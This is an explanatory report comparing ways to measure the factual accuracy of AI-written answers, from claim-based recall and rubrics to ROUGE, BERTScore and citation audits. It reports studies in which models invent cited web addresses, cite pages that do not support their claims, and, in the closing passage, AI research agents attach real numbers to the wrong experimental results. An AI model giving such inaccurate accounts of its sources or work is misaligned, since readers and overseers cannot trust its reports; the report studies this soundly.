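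Weighting may not put Answer B ahead. Suppose the model rates "All participants were adults" 5 on both scales, for a weight of 1, and rates each of the other six facts 2 on both scales, for a weight of 0.25. The weights total 2.5. Answer A covers five of the lower-rated facts, worth 1.25, so its weighted recall is 0.50. Answer B covers only the fact that the parent needs most, worth 1, so its weighted recall is 0.40.

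The researchers also measure recall on only the most important fact or the top five. If only the top fact counted in this example, B would score 1 and A would score 0. In their experiments, models covered a few highly important facts relatively well but were less reliable on the full set.

They tested six models on biographies, LongFact and a third set of prompts called LongForm. These are some of the results with all facts weighted equally.

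| Model and prompts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, LongFact | 38.6% | 42.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, LongFact | 28.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LongForm | 33.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

On LongFact, Gemini made about eight claims for every reference fact, while GPT-4o-mini made about five. Gemini's recall was less than two points higher than GPT-4o-mini's, and its precision was ten points lower. GPT-4o-mini's F1 on LongFact was lower than both its precision and its recall, which can happen when researchers average the F1 scores of individual answers. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This was true on biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

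The scores also depend on the retrieved documents. No model exceeded 14.1% precision on biographies, and most of the failed claims were unsupported rather than contradicted. Some of the unsupported claims may be true but missing from the documents. The researchers acknowledge that missing or conflicting evidence can also distort recall. The method's measure of importance depends on a language model's ratings and on how the evaluator balances relevance against salience.

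### Checking the vital facts separately

Another approach is to score only the most important facts. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) compares two long answers to the question of how many planets the solar system has. One gives the number as nine. The other correctly gives it as eight, but swaps Earth and Venus in its ordered list. Standard precision and recall give the two answers similar, high scores, although only the first gets the number of planets wrong.

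The VITAL metrics use a language model to label each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important for the question, regardless of whether it is true. A similar process labels reference facts taken from source documents. VITAL precision and recall count only the vital items. One further measure flags an answer if any vital claim in it is unsupported, and another flags it if any vital reference fact is missing.

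To test these metrics, the researchers built VitalErrors, which has 6,733 questions. GPT-4o wrote a normal answer to each one, then made two altered versions, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that falsified it. For example, it changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in the first sentence of an answer about Geronimo's tribe. The table gives results for questions with a single correct answer.

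| Measure | Normal | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall, all reference facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| VITAL recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Flagged for a missing vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

FActScore fell by only six points when the key fact was false, and didn't fall at all when it was missing. VITAL precision fell by 24 points when the fact was false, and VITAL recall fell by 25 when it was missing. The flags are less convincing as a test of a single answer, because about half of the normal answers were flagged too. Some of those answers may have had real errors, since GPT-4o wrote them without correction.

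The metrics were less useful for open-ended requests, such as those for someone's biography. For these requests, 87% of normal answers missed at least one vital fact, compared with 91% of answers from which GPT-4o had removed one. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's job, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography. GPT-4o made that decision in their experiments. It also wrote and altered the answers and checked the claims, so any bias in how it selects vital facts could affect both the test and the metrics.

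Other evidence suggests that models don't agree on how important a fact is. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines omissions in AI-written notes of medical consultations. When a program listed the facts in test consultations that the researchers had written themselves, it recovered 646 of 650 in the runs that passed a quality check. But when two leading models graded the importance of the same details, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.177, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Even with a written rubric, two models differed on the severity of 93 out of 613 facts, and the researchers used the lower grade.

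### Rubrics that people have revised

Human reviewers have more influence in GAMUT, a benchmark that researchers at Meta present in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*. It has 1,813 questions, such as what a dish is and how to make it, about photographs taken mostly with smart glasses. Each question has a rubric, a list of about 15 things that a judge model checks for in the answer. Each item is in one of three tiers: Answer-Critical for essential content, Valuable for content that improves the answer, and Context for background.

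The checks can express requirements that a plain list of facts can't. If many dishes use an ingredient, a check can require the answer to name at least two without specifying which. For a question about a process, a check can test whether the steps are in the right order. Isolated facts weren't enough for 98% of the questions.

In each tier, the judge counts the checks that the answer meets (*M*), partly meets (*P*), misses (*S*) or contradicts (*C*). The tier's score is

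(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

The final score weights the three tiers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a lot of background can't make up for a missing essential fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models, at 58.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest checks, 2.6% against Gemini's 4.1%, but came third with 53.1% because it missed more of them. The weakest models' answers left out about two thirds of the checks.

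Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and rubrics and served as the main judge. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same answers, the models ranked in the same order and Gemini's score was again 58.7%. This is good evidence that Gemini did not favour itself as a judge. But both judges used the same rubrics, which could still reward the kinds of facts that Gemini tends to supply. A small in-house team revised the rubrics over two rounds, which should reduce that risk, but what counts as essential still depends on Gemini's drafts and those reviewers. The researchers set the weights themselves, so that an answer covering only the essential content would earn roughly a passing score.

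A simplified rubric for the asthma question, with one check in each tier, shows how much the tiers matter. The Answer-Critical check is that nobody knows whether the drug works for children, the Valuable check is the 18% fall in attacks, and the Context check is that the trial was randomised. Answer A contradicts the first and meets the other two, so it scores −0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1, or −0.2. Answer B meets only the first and scores 0.6. If the rubric's author had swapped the tiers of the first two checks, A would have scored 0.4 and B 0.3.

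## Similarity to a reference answer

Older metrics score an answer by its similarity to a reference answer, without evaluating individual claims. The earliest count shared words, and later ones compare vectors that represent how the words are used. Researchers built these metrics mainly to grade translations and summaries, but also use them in studies of factual accuracy. El Filali and Bedar (2026) object in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a high ROUGE score guarantees only that two texts overlap in wording, not that the facts are right.

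### Counting shared words

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, counts the *n*-grams (sequences of *n* words) that two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. *Not All Is Lost* (2026), a study of personalised language models, gives the metric in its recall form:

ROUGE-N = matched *n*-grams / *n*-grams in the reference

If the reference contains a word twice and the answer contains it once, only one of the two counts as matched. Precision is the same number of matches divided by the number of *n*-grams in the answer, and F1 combines precision and recall as before. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

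"Precision" here means the share of the answer's words that match the reference, and "recall" means the share of the reference's words that match the answer. Neither counts supported claims. The difference matters even when the reference is as short as "attacks fell by 18%".

| Answer | True? | Words shared | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "attacks rose by 18%" | No | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| "attacks dropped by 18%" | Yes | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
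| "18% fewer flare-ups" | Yes | 1 of 3 | 0.29 |

Replacing "fell" with a synonym lowers the score exactly as much as replacing it with its opposite, and the true paraphrase ranks last because it has only 18% in common with the reference.

The asthma answers show the same thing. Suppose a doctor's reference answer is "It is not known whether the drug works for children." Every word of Answer A's unsupported clause, "it works for children", appears in that sentence, so the clause has a ROUGE-1 precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57. Answer B's "whether it works for a child is not known" has an F1 of 0.74. ROUGE-1 ranks B higher, but it gives perfect precision to the one claim in Answer A that a claim checker would reject.

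In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) found an early case of scores rising when errors were added. They took correct one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, inserted up to three errors into each, and scored the results against the article. When the errors did not involve names in the summary, inserting three raised the average ROUGE-L from 9.32 to 9.55 out of 100. Changing "increased by 45%" to "decreased by 45%" in a summary about Scotland's renewable energy output had no effect on ROUGE-L.

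### Matching words by their vectors

BERTScore, published in 2020, addresses the paraphrase problem. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) in both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the text around it. Tokens used in similar ways get similar vectors. BERTScore then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities.

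Let *x*ᵢ be the vectors of the reference's tokens and *y*ⱼ those of the answer's tokens, all scaled to length 1. With |*x*| and |*y*| as the numbers of tokens, the formulas that *COMPASS* (2026) uses to evaluate an LLM judge are

recall = (1/|*x*|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (*x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ)

precision = (1/|*y*|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ)

The dot product *x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ is 1 when two vectors point the same way and smaller when they diverge. The matching is "greedy" because it pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already paired with another. F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

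Some invented similarities show how this affects the example. Suppose that "attacks", "by" and "18%" match their copies in the false answer at 0.95, slightly below 1 because the surrounding words differ, and that "fell" matches "rose" at 0.85. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.925. In the true paraphrase, suppose "attacks" matches "flare-ups" at 0.80, "fell" matches "fewer" at 0.75, "18%" matches itself at 0.95, and "by" matches the nearest word at 0.60. Recall is 0.775, precision is 0.83 and F1 is 0.80. Using vectors raises the paraphrase's score from 0.29 to 0.80, which is still lower than the false answer's 0.925.

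Part of the reason is that models learn a word's vector from the words around it, and "rose" and "fell" both appear near prices, temperatures and percentages. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) traces evidence that opposites have similar vectors back to 2013. Averaging then dilutes the remaining difference. If 99 tokens of a 100-token answer match perfectly and the reversed verb matches at 0.85, the score is 0.9985. An accurate rewording that changes ten words would probably lower the score more.

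*Beyond Fluency* (2026) tested BERTScore on reports of spinal MRI scans by altering the text in controlled ways. Paraphrasing and reversing a negation each lowered the score by 6.6%. Moving a finding to the wrong part of the spine lowered it by only 5.3%, while superficial changes to the report's structure lowered it by 11.5%. A radiologist would rank these changes very differently by seriousness. The effect of negation also depends on the language. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), which covers Indian languages, found that negation lowered BERTScore markedly in Tamil and Telugu and much less in the others.

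BERTScores also tend to fall within a narrow band, which makes them easy to misread. In the BBC experiment, correct summaries averaged 83.76, summaries with three errors averaged about 83.2, and even a summary of an unrelated article scored 80.08. Unlike ROUGE-L, BERTScore did fall with each added error, and Gabriel and colleagues counted it among the better metrics they tested. Users can rescale the scores against a baseline from unrelated text, which spreads them out and makes them easier to read but leaves their order unchanged.

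### Comparing whole texts

The third measure gives the entire sentence or answer a single vector. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A program can accept an answer if the cosine passes a threshold. Because nothing has to match word for word, the measure is less affected by reordering and changes of style than BERTScore is.

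However, one vector has to represent everything in the text, and small details have little influence on it. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists changes that alter the meaning but keep nearly the same wording: attaching an adjective to a different noun, swapping who did what to whom, and adding or moving a "not". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence saying that extra funding "may be available" for certain grants. The sentence had a cosine of 0.96 with a version that said "may very well be available", and 0.98 with its negation. This is a single hand-picked case, but any threshold that accepted the harmless edit here would also have accepted the contradiction.

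### MedMeta and the reversed findings

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested BERTScore on deliberately false medical conclusions. The researchers collected 81 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and asked seven models to write the conclusion of each. In one condition, the models worked from memory after breaking the question into smaller ones. In another, they received the abstracts of all the pooled studies. In the negated condition, they received versions of those abstracts that a language model had rewritten to report the opposite findings, instructed to keep the study design and make the new results medically plausible. None of the seven models rejected the altered evidence, and they wrote coherent but false conclusions from it.

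The researchers compared every conclusion with the published one, using BERTScore and a panel of three LLM judges. The judges used a rubric from 0 to 5, where 5 means equivalent, 1 means substantially different and 0 means contradictory. The rubric covers the main finding, the specific figures and comparisons, the caveats, the clinical implications and any safety results. The table gives the lowest and highest model averages in each condition.

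| Condition | LLM judges (0–5) | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 1.77–2.90 | 0.830–0.850 |
| True abstracts | 2.55–3.16 | 0.835–0.855 |
| Negated abstracts | 0.98–1.19 | 0.840–0.845 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judges' average score fell from 3.16 with true abstracts to 1.01 with negated ones, while BERTScore fell from 0.855 to 0.845. Five of the seven models had a higher BERTScore when their evidence was false, although the differences were smaller than the standard errors.

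The greedy matching explains why so little changed. If one conclusion says a treatment lowers mortality and another says it raises mortality, both name the same treatment, patients and outcome, and both probably end by calling for larger trials. Nearly every token has a close match, including the incorrect verb. The rubric instead starts with the main finding, so a conclusion that reverses it can't earn a high mark by using similar vocabulary.

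The judges also have weaknesses. Their scores correlated with human graders' scores at 0.65 to 0.81, but the graders saw only two models' conclusions from the first two conditions. The judges gave conclusions in the negated condition an average score close to 1, although the rubric reserves 0 for contradictions. Even so, their scores distinguished true evidence from false for every model, which BERTScore did not do for any of them.

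### Length and the MÖVE rankings

BERTScore can also disagree with a claim-based metric for a reason unrelated to falsehood. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models on tasks from German public administration, such as summarizing EU laws, Swiss court decisions and ministry reports. It scored each summary against a human reference using BERTScore, SemScore (the cosine between whole-text vectors) and the Ragas factual correctness metric from the previous section.

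| Model | Rank on factual correctness | Rank on BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 1 | 16 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2 | 29 |

Dalerci and colleagues traced the gap to length. If the reference has 100 words and the answer has 300, many of the extra words have no close match in the reference, and BERTScore's precision falls. The claim-based metric was insensitive to length because the model that extracts the claims produced about as many from long summaries as from short ones. Across the 39 models, the ratio of summary length to reference length correlated at −0.37 with BERTScore and about 0 with factual correctness.

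The two metrics ranked 33 of the models consistently and disagreed only on the other six, whose summaries averaged more than three times the reference's length. The low BERTScores for those six were arguably fair, since someone who asks for a short summary has reason to mark down a long one. But a reader who took BERTScore as a measure of truth would have wrongly concluded that GPT-OSS 120B, one of the six, was among the less accurate models.

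### Newer models, negation and numbers

Embedding models, the programs that produce these vectors, have improved greatly since 2020, and many are now built from LLMs. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them on 1,000 financial questions, each paired with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other gave the same investor a 5% stake. A model passed if the correct answer's vector was closer to the question's than the wrong answer's was.

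Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models built from LLMs averaged 56%, and the older type averaged 51%. Results varied with the format of the number. One model, NV-Embed-v2, reached 74% on decimals such as 0.8, while the average for four-digit whole numbers was exactly 50%.

Choosing the right stake requires determining that 20 is more than 15, which is harder than detecting that an answer's number differs from the reference's. *FinNuE* (2025) tests something closer to the second task. Given altered versions of a financial sentence, BERTScore ranked the version with the nearest number above the one with the furthest about 92% of the time. It failed almost completely at comparing errors across sentences, where a two-point error in revenue growth should have counted about the same as a two-point error in profit margins. An evaluator therefore couldn't rely on one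 cut-off score to catch errors of the same size in every sentence. The next section covers a study that includes embedding similarity as a baseline for spotting misattributed numbers.

Negation remains difficult for some recent models too. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) examined models that search audio recordings by text. For one of them, WAVE-7B, negating a sound in the query changed the query's vector only about 12% as much as naming a different sound did.

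*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) provides the best evidence of progress. Its metric, CHORD, uses vectors from inside a suitably prompted large language model. With a 27-billion-parameter model, CHORD distinguished contradictions and reversed causes from harmless paraphrases. Much smaller models trained to imitate the large one could also do this, though less strongly, while a metric built on MiniLM, a small standard embedding model, could not. Vector-based metrics can therefore be sensitive to reversals. However, CHORD compares one collection of texts with another, so it can show that a system's output has become less coherent but not which answer is false.

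Developers can also at least partly correct this weakness through training. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, wrote a rule-based program to negate sentences and used its output to retrain a similarity metric. The retrained metric did far better on negated sentences and kept its performance on other kinds of change. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) used examples written by an LLM to teach an embedding model about both negation and hedging. Such training may make models worse at general search, as *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* reports in its title for a similar kind of training.

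### What a high or low score is good for

Similarity metrics are still used despite these findings because they take little compute and are useful for some jobs. On ten sentence-similarity tasks in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), an embedding model with 4 billion parameters scored 88.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger LLM, scored 88.5. A fixed embedding model also gives the same pair of texts essentially the same score every time, whereas Dalerci and colleagues found that their LLM judge's scores still fluctuated slightly after they had fixed every setting they could. Evaluators can also use low similarity scores to flag answers that are about the wrong subject or in the wrong language, and can run this check on millions of answers.

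Similarity scores can rank models in nearly the same order as an LLM judge. Across the 39 models in MÖVE, SemScore had a rank correlation of 0.83 with factual correctness, which an LLM judged by comparing each summary with the same reference. A developer who wanted only a rough ordering of models could therefore have saved the cost of the judge. However, the correlation shows only that two ways of comparing a summary with a reference agree, not that either agrees with the facts.

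A correlation between models' averages also doesn't mean that the metric will catch a particular false answer. Weak models tend to do badly at everything. In MÖVE, three small models wrote fewer than half of their summaries in German, although the task required it, and models with this fault also tended to have low BERTScores. Such failures can lower similarity and correctness together, which produces a high correlation even if similarity can't distinguish true summaries from false ones that are just as fluent and on-topic.

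*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether models recognise people by name. An LLM judge sorted about 128,000 answers by whether the model recognised the person. The average similarity to the reference was 0.88 for answers that passed and 0.80 for those that failed, but the two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist still resembles a real one if it gets the research field right.

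*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) measured how well BERTScore agreed with people on individual answers. Three people marked models' answers to short factual questions as right or wrong, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with BERTScore's, counting any score of at least 0.5 as right. Kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.56, where 1 means complete agreement. In 12 of 16 comparisons, BERTScore agreed with people less often than a crude test of whether the answer contained the reference's exact words, largely because BERTScore accepted more wrong answers. A stricter threshold might have improved agreement.

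A stricter threshold also rejects good answers, and *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) suggests this problem can be severe. It used embedding similarity to detect false statements in systems that answer from retrieved documents. The method wrongly flagged none of the sound answers in a test with artificially created errors, half of them in a test with real errors by GPT-3, and all of them in a test with more plausible errors by ChatGPT.

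## Counting citations and checking them

So far in this report, an evaluator has supplied the evidence. Many AI systems now supply their own, as links placed after sentences. The number of links is the easiest thing to measure, but readers can learn little from it about the linked pages. Someone deciding whether to rely on a link would want to ask the six questions in the table, which applies them to Answer A. Link 1 follows the results of the trial, and links 2 and 3 follow "so it works for children".

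| Question | Link 1 | Links 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a citation? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the link open? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the page on the topic? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it support the words before it? | Yes | No |
| Is the source reliable? | Unclear from the answer | Unclear from the answer |
| Did the system use it to form the answer? | Unclear from the answer | Unclear from the answer |

A citation count covers only the first row, where Answer A leads Answer B by three to one. Citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the attached statement, covers the fourth row. A scores 1/3, and B scores 1/1 if the checker accepts a trial in adults as support for "tested only in adults" and doesn't require proof that nobody ran another trial.

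Splitting A into atomic claims changes its score, even though its three links stay the same. Link 1 follows five facts about the trial, so a program that pairs each claim with its source counts five correct citations and two wrong ones, for an accuracy of 5/7, or 0.71.

### What users prefer

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 24,000 paired conversations with models that search the web, and about 12,000 votes on which answer was better. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. A later section discusses raters who take more sources as a sign of credibility.

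In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked people to judge four search engines that answered in prose with links. Answers that people found more useful tended to have lower citation precision, the paper's term for citation accuracy. Liu et al. suggest that some engines copied or closely paraphrased the cited pages. Copied text is easy to support but may not answer the question well. The four engines date from early 2023, so the result may not hold for current ones.

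### Links to pages that do not exist

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited web addresses work. If an address returned an error or failed to connect, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy means the page once existed and the link has gone stale. If they found no copy, they classified the address as hallucinated, meaning it probably never existed.

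They applied this test to ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the system, between 5.4% and 18.5% of links did not work, and between 3.0% and 13.3% had no archived copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report, had the highest rates of both and gave the most links, about 113 per question. OpenAI's deep research agent gave about 41 links per question, but only 3.5% had no archived copy, so a system can give many links without inventing a large share of them.

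A second test used questions that experts had written in 32 fields.

| Model | Links per question | Links that did not work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 4.2% |

GPT-5.1's links failed twice as often as Gemini's, but GPT-5.1 still gave about four times as many working links per question. Whether the extra links help a reader depends on what the pages contain. In healthcare and medicine, the field of the asthma question, 17.4% of Claude's links did not work.

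Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links conservative lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that block automated visitors as broken. However, the archive is incomplete, and a real page it never saved would count as invented, which would push the rate up.

Developers can largely fix broken links. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers, the share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1% for each model. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool doesn't check whether a working page supports the claim it is cited for.

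### Relevant pages that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested that next step. They asked 14 models to research questions on the web and write reports with links, using 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. A program paired each link with the sentences it was meant to support, and each pair then went through three checks:

- **Link Works:** the page opens.
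- **Relevant Content:** an LLM judge finds that the page is on the same topic as the claim.
- **Fact Check:** an LLM judge finds that the page supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates. Missing, contradictory or uncertain support counts as a failure.

| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
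| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
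| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Almost all of GPT-5.4's links opened and nearly 94% led to relevant pages, but fewer than half supported the claim they were cited for. A reader who skimmed a few of the linked pages would probably be reassured. GPT-5 Mini produced the most citations in the study and had the lowest Fact Check score of any OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. The scores of the three open-source models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) are based on fewer reports, because these models produced a report with citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

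The researchers then varied how many times two of the models could call their search tools. The table gives the Fact Check scores at some of the limits they tried.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The scores for working links and relevant pages never fell below 92% for either model. A dashboard that tracked only those two scores would not have shown that GPT-5.4's factual support fell by more than three quarters.

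Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they combine many pages. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The pairing program may also account for part of the decline. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no link of its own, so a model fails those pairs if the link supports only the last sentence. With only two models tested, it is too early to say how general the decline is.

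### Citation recall and precision

Marking each link pass or fail doesn't suit a sentence that draws on two pages when neither page supports all of it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with ALCE, a benchmark that judges a sentence's citations together. ALCE reports two scores, which use familiar names in new senses.

**Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. For each sentence, a program joins the cited passages into one text. If an entailment model classifies the whole sentence as entailed by that text, the sentence scores 1. Otherwise, or if it has no citation, it scores 0.

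**Citation precision** is the share of citations that pass a second test. If the sentence scored 0 on recall, all its citations score 0. If it scored 1, a citation still scores 0 when it is unneeded, which requires both of these conditions:

- The cited passage does not support *s* by itself.
- The remaining citations still support *s* without it.

Suppose a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5. Passages 4 and 5 support it together but not separately, and passage 2 doesn't support it alone. Passage 2 is unnecessary, so the sentence's citation precision is 2/3. A passage that supports the whole sentence alone always counts as precise, even if another one does too. Gao and colleagues allow this duplication because readers may want several sources for a critical claim such as medical advice.

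ALCE treats each sentence as one statement, so Answer A gets 0 for both recall and precision. Even link 1 scores 0, because its sentence also contains the unsupported clause about children. Answer B gets 1 for both if the entailment model accepts that the effect on a child is unknown when all the participants were adults, and 0 for both otherwise.

Scoring each clause separately gives a different result. A's recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1/3. B's precision is 1, but its recall is also 1/2, because no link follows "whether it works for a child is not known". Writers can find a page to cite for a finding more easily than for the absence of one.

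The rule for unneeded citations can also go wrong when a passage supports only part of a sentence. Suppose a sentence says that a trial had 412 participants, all of them adults. Passages 1 and 3 give the number, and passage 2 gives the ages. Passages 1 and 3 each count as unneeded, because either one is enough when combined with passage 2. Precision is therefore 1/3, although removing both would leave the number without a source. The researchers' human graders could give credit for partial support, and would presumably have passed all three. Agreement between ALCE and these graders had a kappa of 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision.

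Given five retrieved passages, the ChatGPT of 2023 had a citation recall of 73.6% on ambiguous factual questions and 51.1% on "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. The second figure is close to one Rao and colleagues quote from the 2023 study of search engines, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

Answers with better content can have worse citations. ChatGPT also answered the Reddit questions from memory, and a program then cited the best-matching passage for each sentence. These answers covered 18.6% of the reference claims, compared with 12.0% when ChatGPT read the passages first, but their citation recall was only 15.5%. Conversely, a system that returned the top search result word for word and cited it got almost perfect citation scores. ALCE detects this copying by measuring fluency separately. When the system copied only the first two sentences, it scored low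 on correctness.

Choosing answers by their citation score can also inflate the score. The researchers had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On the ambiguous questions in the human evaluation, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points but the human graders' score by only 4.6.

### DeepTRACE and the sources that an answer could have cited

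ALCE doesn't check whether a better source was available among those the system had listed. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, do so with two grids that have a row for each statement and a column for each source. A cell in the citation matrix, *C*, is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if not. A cell in the factual support matrix, *F*, is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it there. Then

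citation accuracy = Σ(*C* ⊙ *F*) / Σ*C*

citation thoroughness = Σ(*C* ⊙ *F*) / Σ*F*

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each cell in one grid by the matching cell in the other, so the numerator of both fractions is the number of correct citations. Σ*C* is the number of citations in the answer, and Σ*F* is the number of correct citations it could have included.

The researchers' example has seven statements and five sources.

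| Statement | Sources cited | Cited sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | None |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | None |
| 7 | None | None |

Four of the seven citations are correct, so accuracy is 4/7, or 0.57. The support matrix has ten cells marked 1, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 0.40. No listed source supports statement 3. Statement 6 has support on the list, but the answer cites the wrong source for it, and a reader who clicked the link couldn't tell from that page that another listed source supports the statement.

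High thoroughness is not always desirable. If four listed pages all support a sentence, an answer must cite all four to score 1, though most readers need only one. An unsupported claim doesn't lower thoroughness, because it adds nothing to *F*. If the pages behind links 2 and 3 don't report the trial, Answer A has a thoroughness of 1.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems in an audit dated August 2025. Some questions were matters of public debate and others came from experts. The table shows the results for five research modes and GPT-5's ordinary web search. The last column gives the share of statements relevant to the question that no listed source supported.

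| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the published table but 40.3% in the accompanying text. The three search engines in the rest of the audit had accuracies between about 40% and 68%.

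YouChat came second on both citation scores, but its sources supported only a quarter of its relevant statements. Citation accuracy ignores statements without citations and gives credit for citations on statements that don't help answer the question. Even for GPT-5's deep research mode, the best system here, about 40 of the roughly 200 citations per answer would have been wrong at its average accuracy.

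An LLM judge filled in the support matrices because the audit required around 80,000 checks. On 100 checks that people also made, its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.62, so small differences between systems mean little. The researchers also left out the roughly 15% of pages that their program couldn't read, some behind paywalls and others missing. The audit therefore doesn't lower a system's citation accuracy for linking to an invented page, although such a link is as useless to the reader as a wrong one.

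### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

A source can contain the exact number in a claim without supporting the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied this in papers by AI research agents, which run experiments and write up the results. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. The benchmark's organisers had released the agents' files, so the researchers could try to trace each reported number to the experiment that produced it.

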